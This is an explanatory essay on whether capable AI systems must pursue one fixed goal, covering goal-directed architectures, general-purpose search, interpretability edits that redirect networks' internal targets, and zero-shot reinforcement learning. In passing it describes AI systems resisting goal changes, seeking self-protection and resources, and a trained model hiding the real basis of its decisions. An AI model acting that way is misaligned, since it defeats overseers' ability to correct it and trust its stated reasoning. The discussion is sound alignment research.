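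Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (1987), applies the idea to every difficulty it encounters. Soar repeatedly selects an operation, using stored rules that propose operations and give preferences among them. If the rules don't settle what to do next, for example because they propose no operation, give no preference between two, or give conflicting preferences, Soar reaches an "impasse". It then creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse and applies all its problem-solving machinery to that subgoal. If a route planner built this way couldn't choose between the ring road and the town route, it would adopt the goal of finding out which was better, and might simulate both.

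Soar matches the argument closely, because it sets a subgoal exactly where its stored knowledge runs out. But once it resolves an impasse, it stores the result as a new rule, so that in a similar situation it can take the same step without deliberating again. Soar's rules also fire whenever their conditions hold, without being chosen, and the program deliberates only about operations. So even in an architecture organised around goals, much of the thinking is not selected at the time for its expected results.

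Designers built such programs to pursue goals. The programs' success shows that directed steps can solve many kinds of problem, but not that other methods would fail.

### Following rules on new problems

A problem can be new even though every step towards solving it is familiar. A mathematician faced with a conjecture that nobody has seen before may follow a stored routine that she uses for every conjecture, such as trying small cases and then looking for a counterexample. In an extreme case, a program could check every possible proof in order of length. It would eventually prove any provable theorem without choosing anything, but most interesting theorems would take far too long.

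In the philosopher John Broome's theory, to reason is to bring some attitudes to mind, such as beliefs or intentions, and form a new one from them by following a rule that you endorse, even if you couldn't state the rule. Dietrich and Staras (2022) formalize this theory in *Reasoning in attitudes*. One rule takes you from believing p, and believing that if p then q, to believing q. Another takes you from intending an end, and believing that it requires some means, to intending the means. On this view, means-end reasoning is one kind of rule among several, and someone who draws a conclusion by a different rule need not have chosen that step for its results.

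However, a reasoner with a list of rules still has to choose which ones to apply. Anyone with a few thousand beliefs could spend all day drawing valid but useless conclusions from them. Since time is still limited, it seems natural to say that a reasoner applies the rules that are likely to help.

That answer doesn't cover an example that Dietrich and Staras adapt from Broome. You intend to visit Venice, and you believe that the boat and the train are equally good and are the only ways to get there. The rules let you form an intention to take the boat or an intention to take the train, and nothing in them stops you from forming both. One solution they consider is that you first reason to the intention to take one or the other, and then an automatic process settles which. They compare this to buying the bottle of wine on the left because you happened to see it first. On this account, no expected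 difference in results explains why you take the boat rather than the train. Taking the boat still serves your goal of getting to Venice, so the exception is small, but it means that a step can serve a goal without being chosen over the alternatives because of that goal.

### Thoughts that arrive unbidden

You can set yourself the task of remembering a former neighbour's name, but you can't choose to think of the name, because you would already need to have it in mind. In *Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity* (2003), the philosopher Galen Strawson argues that most thinking is like this. We can direct our attention to a subject and drag it back when it wanders, but then we wait, and the thoughts just happen. If Strawson is right, people don't select most of their thoughts, by expected results or in any other way.

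Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way argue in *What is Reasoning?* (2018) that to reason is to aim to get things right, which for belief roughly means ending up with true beliefs. On their view, a daydream that happened to run through the same sentences as a proof would not be reasoning, because the daydreamer would not be trying to get things right.

Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, addresses thoughts that seem to come by themselves. People often deliberate by asking themselves questions and answering them. The philosopher Keith Frankish holds that reasoning is only partly intentional, because the questions are intentional and the answers are not. For example, we can ask ourselves what to order from a menu and find that no answer comes. Frankfort replies that we both ask and answer in order to reach a decision. Neither act needs its own intention, because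 each counts as intentional through its part in achieving the goal of the whole deliberation. On this account, answers feel less active because reasoning is exploratory.

Frankfort's account would give every step of Monday's proof the same aim, since the steps all belong to one episode. It leaves open whether Monday's episode and Tuesday's share a goal. Frankfort also concedes to Strawson that some intentions must form spontaneously. If an intention has to guide every episode of reasoning, we can't have reasoned our way to all of those intentions, because that would require an infinite regress. Russell and Wefald's formula faces the same regress.

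The dispute is about whether a *person* does the selecting, and claim A doesn't depend on that. When you wonder whether the bridge will be open, you usually think of the tide or the boat traffic, and seldom of a tune from the radio. An unconscious process has sorted the candidate thoughts. Strawson's observations are compatible with a process that sorts them by their likely use, but also with one that sorts them by mere association. We would have to know how the process works to decide between these.

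### Thinking by habit

In machine learning, a system's thoughts can be useful even though the system never forecast their use. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies learners that don't look ahead but become more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. It defines thinking as actions that neither earn reward nor change the outside world, but lead the system to act in a way that earns more reward later. At each step, the system either acts or changes its own "thought state", which affects what it does next. Thinking delays the reward, which makes the reward count for less.

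They prove that the best possible policy never thinks, because thinking would only delay a system that already has the right action for every situation. Thinking helps only a system that would otherwise do something worse, and only if the improvement outweighs the delay. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a single thought has to raise the expected reward by more than 11%. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule, but here the learning process enforces it, without the system calculating whether a thought is worth the delay.

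Hanna and Corrado also built a small example on a 5-by-5 grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners, producing the letter A whenever it set off for the bottom right and B whenever it set off for the top left. The letters had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the network for visiting the bottom right followed by the top left. The pre-trained network learned this task much faster when it could produce the letters than when it couldn't, and networks without the pre-training never learned it. After training, the network produced A, went to the bottom right, produced B and went to the top left.

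The network's training involved no forecasting, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the trained network forecast anything, though an observer would probably say it had made a plan. If the experimenters had reversed the order of the corners, it would presumably have kept producing A first until further training changed the habit. A rat behaves similarly when it keeps pressing the lever after the pellets have made it ill.

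Arbital calls such systems *pseudoconsequentialist*. For example, a program that learns to play Pong may have no model of what moving the paddle will do. It repeats moves that led to wins before, and they lead to wins again because Pong doesn't change. In a loose sense, the program still makes those moves because they lead to wins.

Training can preserve a reasoning step that never contributed to any result, because the step once accompanied success. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a language model that writes out its reasoning before approving or denying applications. The model gets more reward for approving Canadians and denying Americans, but isn't told this. At first it approves some Canadians by luck, with reasoning that doesn't mention Canada, and the training reinforces that reasoning along with the decision.

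The same doubt arises about people. Byrnes gives ordering a *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake, as an example of a plan made with foresight. *Social agency* suggests that Byrnes may just have learned from other people to associate hunger with ordering that cake. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single order. We would have to see what the customer did if the café had run out, or if the customer had just eaten.

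Defenders of the argument can reply that habits are enough only for familiar problems. A habit of mind that picked out useful thoughts on one new problem after another would have to depend on what makes thoughts useful, and that seems hard to do without something like an estimate of where they lead. Arbital adds that strong enough optimisation may produce real forecasting even where nobody intended it. Natural selection produced people who plan, without planning itself. Hanna and Corrado cite Bush and colleagues (2025), who found that a network trained without a built-in planner had learned to propose and evaluate sequences of future moves.

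This reply gives a reason to expect forecasting in a system that handles a wide range of new problems. It doesn't show that every step needs a forecast, and the regress rules that out. It also relies on learned estimates where they are least trustworthy. Byrnes points out that intelligence consists largely of coming up with new ideas, which a learned value function is most likely to misjudge. The defensible version of claim A is therefore weaker than the one in the numbered argument. When a system solves new problems well, results have shaped which steps it takes, either through a forecast it makes at the time or through earlier learning. Only the forecast makes a step goal-directed in the sense that the step changes when the desired result changes.

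### Aiming only to know

Many steps of reasoning don't aim at anything outside the reasoner. Monday's prover looks for a counterexample to find out whether a lemma is true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls one broad class of such activity "learning by thinking". People and AI systems can learn this way without new observations, for example by explaining something to themselves or running a thought experiment.

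These steps fit claim A, since finding the answer to a question can be a goal. But if claim A is true only because each step aims to find something out, it gives little reason to expect the system to care what happens to the world. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a system to protect itself and gather resources depend on a goal that extends into the future, but a search for a counterexample may take only a second.

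An AI that wants only to know things can still do harm. Byrnes imagines one so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. Unlike the prover, which is finished once it answers its question, this AI always has more digits to calculate. So it matters whether a step's aim can be completed, as well as whether it concerns the outside world.

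### From a goal for each step to one goal for all

Even if claim A is true without exception, it doesn't give a system one overall goal, any more than the letters in a postbag must all go to one house. Let s stand for a step and g for a goal. Then:

$$\forall s\,\exists g\ \mathrm{Aims}(s,g)\qquad\not\Rightarrow\qquad\exists g\,\forall s\ \mathrm{Aims}(s,g)$$

It is a mistake to infer from claim A, that every step aims at some goal, that there is a single goal at which every step aims. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suspected Aristotle of this mistake. If we do one thing for the sake of another, and that for the sake of a third, the chain has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't follow that all chains stop at the same place.

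Anscombe's point shows what a valid argument would need. One could add two premises: each step's goal is either terminal or a means to some further goal, and every such chain ends. Many people would accept both for a well-designed system, but together they establish only that each step serves *some* terminal goal. Concluding that there is a single terminal goal requires the further premise that all the chains end in the same one, which is most of what claim C says. The rest of claim C is that the goal never changes, which would need a separate argument.

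Steps that each make sense on their own can still defeat the task they belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny needs to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would give him the bread but use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. To avoid this, Kenny has to judge the loaf by its effect on the whole display. A system that reliably completes long tasks must likewise have some way to check its steps against the task, which is a good reason to expect it to have goals for individual tasks, such as a particular proof or route.

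The same reasoning doesn't support a goal that covers both days unless the tasks compete. If the proof and the route both need the computer for the same hour, something has to decide which gets it. That could be a single ranking of outcomes inside the system, but it could also be a first-come, first-served rule or a person who schedules the tasks.

Other additions to the argument would connect the tasks from inside the system. A capable system might have to choose consistently across all its tasks, training every step on one score might leave it with one goal, or the system might unify its own motives. Byrnes lists three arguments that people give for expecting AI to care ruthlessly and exclusively about outcomes. They are based on competition between AIs, competition within a single mind, and training, and Byrnes thinks all three point in the right direction. In the single-mind version,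 which appears in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a system starts with some preferences about outcomes and some about other things, such as keeping promises, and the preferences about outcomes override the others as the system reflects on them.

Byrnes nevertheless rejects the view that any powerful AI must care only about outcomes. People care about other things as well, and societies of people still developed science and a global economy. Even if reflection left a system with only preferences about outcomes, it could have several. It might care about the proof on Monday and the parcels on Tuesday, with no further goal that both serve.

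## Planners that take the goal as an input

A planner is a process that takes a problem or goal and searches for steps that would solve or achieve it. If a system's planner took the goal as an input, the system could prove theorems on Monday and plan routes on Tuesday, with no further goal that both tasks serve. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term *general-purpose search* for a planner that can take any goal from a wide class and return a plan for it. His example is a colleague who, over a couple of years at work, did very different tasks, most of them only once, and still did them decently.

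Such a planner is *retargetable*, meaning that it can pursue a different goal just as capably when given one. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which no efficient program could do. Planning is only one part of problem solving, since a system also has to gather information, model its surroundings and carry out the plan.

### Changing the destination

A*, pronounced "A star", is a standard method for finding the shortest route between two points. Suppose a van is at A1 on this map and has to reach D1. It can move one square at a time, but not diagonally, and walls fill C1 and C2.

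| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | open | open | open | open |
| **2** | open | open | wall | open |
| **1** | van | open | wall | destination |

For each square it reaches, A* adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps still to go. The estimate here is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the destination, ignoring walls. A* examines the square with the lowest total next. If two totals are equal, this version picks the square with the lower estimate.

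| Square examined | Steps taken | Estimated steps left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| D3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| D2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| D1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The search first heads straight for the destination and runs into the wall at B1, then again at B2. Moving to B3 would raise the total to 7, so the search first goes back to A2, where the total is only 5. It finds no better route that way, so it continues through B3 and around the top of the wall. The estimate is never higher than the true distance, so the seven-step route is guaranteed to be as short as any.

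If the destination changes to A3, the search examines A1, then A2, then A3, and stops. The map, the rule for choosing the next square and the formula for the estimate all stay the same. The estimates change (A2's falls from 4 to 1), but the program calculates them itself from the new destination. A program that had instead stored the best move towards D1 from every square would need a new table, like the tic-tac-toe player that kept completing rows after the rules changed.

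### Where the heuristics come from

The estimate in A* is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing steps without working out all their consequences. Any planner needs heuristics on a problem of realistic size, and this seems to count against general-purpose search. Straight-line distance is useful for planning a drive but not for moderating an online debate. If every kind of problem needs its own heuristics, a planner might be good only at the problems for which it already has some.

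One of Wentworth's answers is that a planner can generate heuristics automatically by *relaxing* the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. If the van could drive through walls, it would get from A1 to D1 in three steps, which is the estimate A* used. Removing a constraint can't make the shortest route longer, so an estimate made this way is never too high. The method also works for problems other than finding routes. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might begin by ignoring every constraint except time and looking for a gap in their calendar, which rules out most possible plans. They can then bring back the other constraints, such as which shop is nearby and how long the frozen food will last.

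Wentworth also observes that many heuristics depend on the environment much more than on the goal. On the small map, every route between the left and right sides passes through C3. A planner that has learned this can use it for any trip across the map. Similarly, a person with very little free time benefits from looking for a gap in the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout.

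Knowing about C3 also lets the planner split the first problem in two: finding a route from A1 to C3, which takes four steps, and one from C3 to D1, which takes three. The planner can run the same search on both, changing only the end points. The search must therefore accept C3 as a destination, even though no user has asked for a route there. In general, a planner that sets its own subproblems this way needs a search it can retarget. The General Problem Solver did this when it made getting a battery a subgoal of driving to nursery school. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain this kind of search partly because one search that handles every subproblem is more compact than a separate method for each.

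This only partly supports claim B, that the same reasoning ability can serve any of many goals. A planner that gives itself subgoals has to accept the kind that come up, which on this map are squares, but it might have no way to accept another kind of goal, such as using the least fuel. A planner could also be retargetable from within and still have a fixed goal, if it gave itself thousands of different destinations along the way but its outermost goal was always to reach D1.

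### Generality as the ability to take any goal

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who comments on the risks of AI, calls an AI *goal-complete* if it can take an arbitrary goal as its input and act to steer the future effectively towards it. The term is an analogy with *Turing-complete*, which describes a machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. Shapira counts people as goal-complete but not other animals, because a person can understand almost any goal concerning the physical world and can often think of something useful to do about it. Shapira expects AI to move from special-purpose to general-purpose systems, as computing hardware did. The arcade game Breakout, released in 1976, ran on circuits that could only play Breakout, while a modern microwave oven contains a general-purpose processor and a program that controls the oven.

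One reader objected that random trial meets this definition. A driver at A1 who chose every move at random would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of reaching D1 in seven moves, but would eventually reach it and every other open square. The reader therefore thought the interesting part of the definition was the word "effectively", not the range of goals. The reader also pointed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no method beats random choice on average over *all* possible goals. Most of those goals, such as one specifying the position of every atom in the universe, are nothing like the ones people have.

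Shapira conceded that an AI that steers very slowly or weakly is a degenerate case, but replied that the same complaint applies to Turing-completeness, since one could describe a machine that lists every possible output in turn. In Shapira's view, "goal-completeness" is a useful term because some real systems, including people, steer well towards a very wide range of goals and most do not. The reader still seems right about the word "effectively", because goal-completeness, unlike Turing-completeness, is a matter of degree and depends on which goals we include and how quickly the system has to achieve them.

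The history of electronics is also weaker support than it looks. An engineer in the same discussion pointed out that designers choose the simplest controller that will do the job, and predicted that they would cut a general AI down to a narrow one for the same reason. Shapira agreed that this would sometimes happen.

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, give a definition that does mention speed: generality of intelligence is the degree to which a system can do "work on command". In their example, a factory system assembling widget X is ordered to stop at once and start assembling widget Y, with most of its old tools, a few new ones, and a list of defects to avoid. A system does work on command if it can respond at any time to a change in its task or surroundings, accept both goals to achieve and constraints to respect, and reuse what it learned from earlier tasks with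 little effort. To do this, it keeps its knowledge of causes separate from its goals and combines the two again whenever either changes. Trying actions at random fails this test because the system has to meet deadlines with limited resources.

The A* program doesn't change when the destination moves from D1 to A3, because the new destination arrives as data. Language models receive their tasks in the same way, and GPT-6 Astra could even work out the unstated objectives of the ARC-AGI-3 games. These examples count against the argument Steunebrink and colleagues made in 2022 that a network trained by deep learning can't do work on command because its weights stay the same after training. A network with fixed weights does have more trouble with the requirement to learn on the job, since it has to keep whatever it learns in its working text or in files. Steunebrink and colleagues designed Holon,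 which combines symbolic and numerical reasoning, to meet their definition, but their paper reports no tests of it.

### Replacing the target of a search

If a trained network contained something like A*, a person who found where it stored the destination could change it. Wentworth has proposed aligning AI this way. He assumes that training produces a general-purpose search and that the system's internal concepts are close enough to ours to express the goal we want. Researchers would then use interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what a network represents, to find the search and the right concept, and would make that concept the search's goal.

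Setting a system's goal directly would solve the problem that its goal may differ from its training objective. People would still have to choose the right goal, and the system would have to not resist the change. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Rohin Shah doubted that changing the target would be enough. A model might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but most of the work could lie in deciding which plans to consider. In A*, a heuristic guides that decision, and Shah thought that a powerful AI's heuristics would be highly specialised for its particular goal. Wentworth replied that relaxing a problem's constraints can produce new heuristics.

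Shah then distinguished two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. The first uses search as a tool, and another part of the system chooses the subgoals, the problem statement and the heuristics. The hard part of alignment would be aligning that part, and retargeting the search might not change it. The second system only ever searches for ways to achieve one goal. Shah saw no reason for training to give it a general search when heuristics specific to that goal would be more efficient.

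Wentworth answered that a search will call itself on many subproblems, and that people should change only the outermost call. The system could still set itself subgoals, but they would all serve the new goal. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way, and had no strong reason to think the proposal would fail on such a system. But Shah still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor part.

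Shah doubted that we could easily retarget an adult human, even if we could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought we could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He thought most people have a retargetable search but seldom use it, and rely mostly on stored answers.

Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would work for any goal, but its heuristics estimate the chance of winning. If the goal were to end up with as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be nearly useless. Stockfish would still be a planner with a replaceable goal, but a much worse one. Human planning may have a similar weakness, as suggested by the trouble people have finding the longest, rather than the shortest, tour through a set of points. So a proposal to retarget a search has to specify how much ability the planner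 may lose.

### Editing small networks

Researchers have tried to redirect trained networks by changing their activations. An early attempt, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), used a network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

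About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like a rough map of the maze. They found that in 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. In one of the 11, they set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, to a high value at another place on the map. The network often went to that place instead of to the real cheese.

They also copied all 11 channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at a crucial fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected behaviour mainly by indicating where the cheese was.

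The network was only partly retargetable. The edits worked less well the farther the chosen place was from the route to the top right-hand corner, and none worked as well as moving the cheese, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues had found something like the destination given to A*, but only for goals that are places in a maze, and they did not show that the network searches for a route.

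*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a search inside a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network stores its planned moves in particular channels. It extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. When a path hits an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps so that another path can take over.

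When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the contents of 37 randomly chosen channels that hold paths, the network's rate of solving puzzles fell by 41%. Wiping the 37 channels that don't hold paths reduced it by about 10%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Bush and colleagues, shows that editing the internal state of the same kind of network can make it form a different plan.

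This method is much closer to A*. It takes the positions of the boxes and marked squares as inputs, and it works far beyond the boards the network learned it on. But its only kind of goal is to get boxes onto marked squares, and Sokoban has no other kind that researchers could easily substitute.

*Searching for Goals*, a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, therefore used Craftax, a game modelled on Minecraft in which the player fights monsters, gathers resources and makes tools. The researchers trained a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps of play, then trained probes to identify its current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game screen's contents, because a player's surroundings and possessions usually make it obvious what to do next. Steering the network with the probes' results didn't make it pursue other goals.

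A second approach worked better. The researchers trained copies of the network for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original network. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy at the new task. *Searching for Goals* concludes that the network has reflexes that are at least partly retargetable, but no long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal. Each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, and the researchers found no common part that could accept any goal. Even this conclusion may overstate how retargetable the network is, since the extra training could have taught it some of the new behaviour instead of just selecting behaviour it already had.

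In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of other agents, which were visiting coloured places in a certain order. The training data did not include the agents' goals, but a probe could still identify from a network's activations which place an agent was heading for. The probe's predictions became more confident as the network processed more of the agent's moves.

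The researchers then added a small controller in the middle of the network, with a separate version for each destination g. At every step it changed the activations e as follows:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

Here U is a grid of numbers that the researchers trained for that destination while leaving the original network unchanged. With a controller in place, a network that had only predicted other agents' actions went to the chosen destination itself. By switching controllers at the right moments, the researchers got it to complete, with a high success rate, longer sequences of destinations in orders that never appeared in training. One version of the experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, so the network also had to control the robot's joints.

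In this case the same skills served many goals, and only one part changed. But the researchers had to train a controller for each goal, and every destination was one that agents in the data had visited. The results also show that reading a goal and changing it are different problems. The destination could be read from the middle of the network through to the end, but the controllers worked best in the middle, presumably because the later layers turn the destination into particular movements.

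### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model produces text one piece at a time, so it might begin a line of verse without having chosen the line's last word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation and contrasts it with planning, in which the model chooses the rhyming word first and then writes the line to end with it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme. Before the model began that line, they found active features (patterns in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". The model normally ended its line with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading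 up to the rhyme also changed. In 25 other poems, they inserted the feature for an unrelated word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

This closely resembles A*. The researchers changed one internal target without changing the model's knowledge of English, and the model found a way to reach the new target. But the target was only a line away, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

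Several groups have since looked for the same kind of planning in models whose weights are public. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of it in 23 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable values). Steering the models changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Steering also worked for answers to questions.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if something inside it both causes a later word and shapes the earlier words to fit that word. In their simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model must already represent "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its "accountant" features made it worse at choosing "an".

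Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models to a new rhyme in a couplet about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models seldom wrote towards it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time and do not use a single mechanism for all of them. This is evidence against a general-purpose search in models of that size. They also found that planning improved with size, so larger models might plan in a more unified way.

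A model can also represent a future rhyme without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations at the line break. The probes worked better on larger models in all three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models apparently retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line only when producing the rhyming word, which is closer to improvisation than to planning.

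Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on much smaller models. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's result applies, not a refutation of it.

An edit can change what a system does without giving it the intended goal. *ManipScope* (2026) tested a robot controller that represents the near future internally. It replaced that representation with one from a task with a different target. The commands to the robot's joints changed, but on average they favoured the new target by only about half a millimetre, which could have been chance. Arghal and colleagues had similar difficulty redirecting the model in their grid world.

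These mixed results matter more for Wentworth's proposal than for claim B. Anyone can redirect a language model by typing a different request, whether or not the model keeps its goal in one editable place. Wentworth's proposal needs a way to change the outermost goal from inside the model. In the couplet experiments, that goal would be to write a line that rhymes, and the planned word is a subgoal. When Anthropic's researchers inserted "green" as the planned word after a first line ending in "light", Claude wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The part of the model that composes the line followed the new subgoal even though it conflicted with the request for a rhyme.

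## What can be learned before any goal is given

The A* program could head for D1 or A3 because somebody had already given it the map. A system without a map would have to learn one, and it could start before anyone told it where to go. The more a system can learn this way, the less its abilities depend on any particular goal. That would strengthen claim B, provided learning without a goal doesn't take far too long.

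Reinforcement learning offers a way to test what a system can learn before it is given a goal. In a first phase, the system learns how its surroundings respond to its actions but receives no reward. In a second phase, someone supplies a reward and the system has to do well straight away. Researchers call this *zero-shot* reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it strictly, forbidding both further training and planning in the second phase.

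### Policies that take a goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy* chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. The van's map has ten open squares, so the policy could be a table of 90 moves, one for each pair of a starting square and a different destination. The van could then reach any open square without searching, so a system can be retargetable without containing a planner.

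Bigger problems need a network instead of a table. Designers usually choose a family of goals, such as reaching any given square, and train the network by rewarding it for success. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, point out that such a network can't then be used for a different kind of goal. If it was trained to reach any single square, it can't simply be given the goal of reaching the nearer of two squares, or of avoiding one square on the way to another.

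### Separating results from their value

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more flexible method. The system keeps a record of what each of its policies leads to, separate from how much those results are worth. Suppose a foraging robot has learned two policies. Following the river would bring it 2 units of food and 5 of water, while going to the orchard would bring it 4 of food and 1 of water.

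| Policy | Food | Water | Score if food and water are worth 1 each | Score if food is worth 3 and water 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Orchard | 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

The river is better under the first weighting and the orchard under the second. The robot can switch as soon as it receives the new weights, because the amounts of food and water stay the same. The orchard is better whenever food is worth more than twice as much as water.

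The *successor features* of a policy are the amounts it can expect to collect:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi_t\right]\qquad\text{value}=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Here the robot is in situation s, takes action a and then follows policy π. The list φ gives the food and water it collects at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later amounts count for less, and w is the list of weights. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) calls each weight a "preference" for a feature. In this design, anyone can change the preferences by replacing a short list of numbers.

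The robot can also combine its policies. At each step it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) cites a theorem that the combination does at least as well as each stored policy. But the combination may still miss a better policy that the robot never learned, such as one that would collect 5 units of each.

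The method also depends on which features the designers chose. If they told the robot to count only food and water, it has no information about shelter. The method also assumes that a goal is a weighted sum of the features, and some goals aren't, such as collecting equal amounts of each. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are still possible for such goals. Finally, the robot had to learn the two stored policies, normally by pursuing earlier goals.

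### Learning with no reward from outside

One way to avoid choosing features is to count visits to every possible situation. The van's map would need ten features, one for each square, and any reward that depends on the van's position would be a weighted sum of these features. A robot arm or a video game has far too many situations for this, so Touati and Ollivier's method compresses the list into what they call a *forward-backward representation*.

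The system learns two functions, F and B, which each produce a list of d numbers. F(s, a, z) summarises where the system will go if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy labelled z. B(s′) summarises the ways of reaching situation s′. Training adjusts the two until, for every pair of situations,

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\approx\frac{\text{expected visits to } s'}{\text{frequency of } s' \text{ in the training data}}$$

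where later visits again count for less. The label z is also a list of d numbers, and the policy it names always takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.

When someone supplies a reward r, the system calculates the label for it:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r(s')\,B(s')\right]$$

The label z_r is the average of reward times B over the situations in the training data. Multiplying F by z_r sums the expected visits times the reward over all situations, which gives the policy's expected total reward. The policy labelled z_r therefore always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, based on an accurate forecast of its own results. Changing a single step can't improve such a policy, and in problems of this type, that means no other policy is better. The proof assumes perfect training and a large enough d.

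To send the van to D1 while keeping it out of A2, we could set z to B(D1) − λB(A2), where λ measures how bad it is to enter A2. The van should then set off through B1, without planning and without having practised that combination.

The system still works on a great many made-up goals during training. Training repeatedly picks a random z and improves the policy with that label, and Touati and Ollivier note that these random labels correspond to random rewards. Each goal is temporary, and none comes from outside the system. This fits claim A reasonably well, and claim C is clearly false of this learning process.

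Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The best version reached target positions as well as networks trained specifically for that task. It could also avoid forbidden positions and go to the nearer of two targets. When d was too small, the system represented the reward's location imprecisely, and in one maze it often stopped right next to its goal.

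### How zero-shot agents compare with specialists

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) reports a larger comparison on 13 tasks. The zero-shot systems learned from recorded movements without rewards. For each task, a specialist learned from the same recordings with the rewards added. Given good recordings, the forward-backward method reached 85% of the specialists' performance. This result is interesting because the method used a compact summary. Touati and colleagues point out that zero-shot learning would be easy if practicality didn't matter, because one could list all possible rewards and learn the best policy for each.

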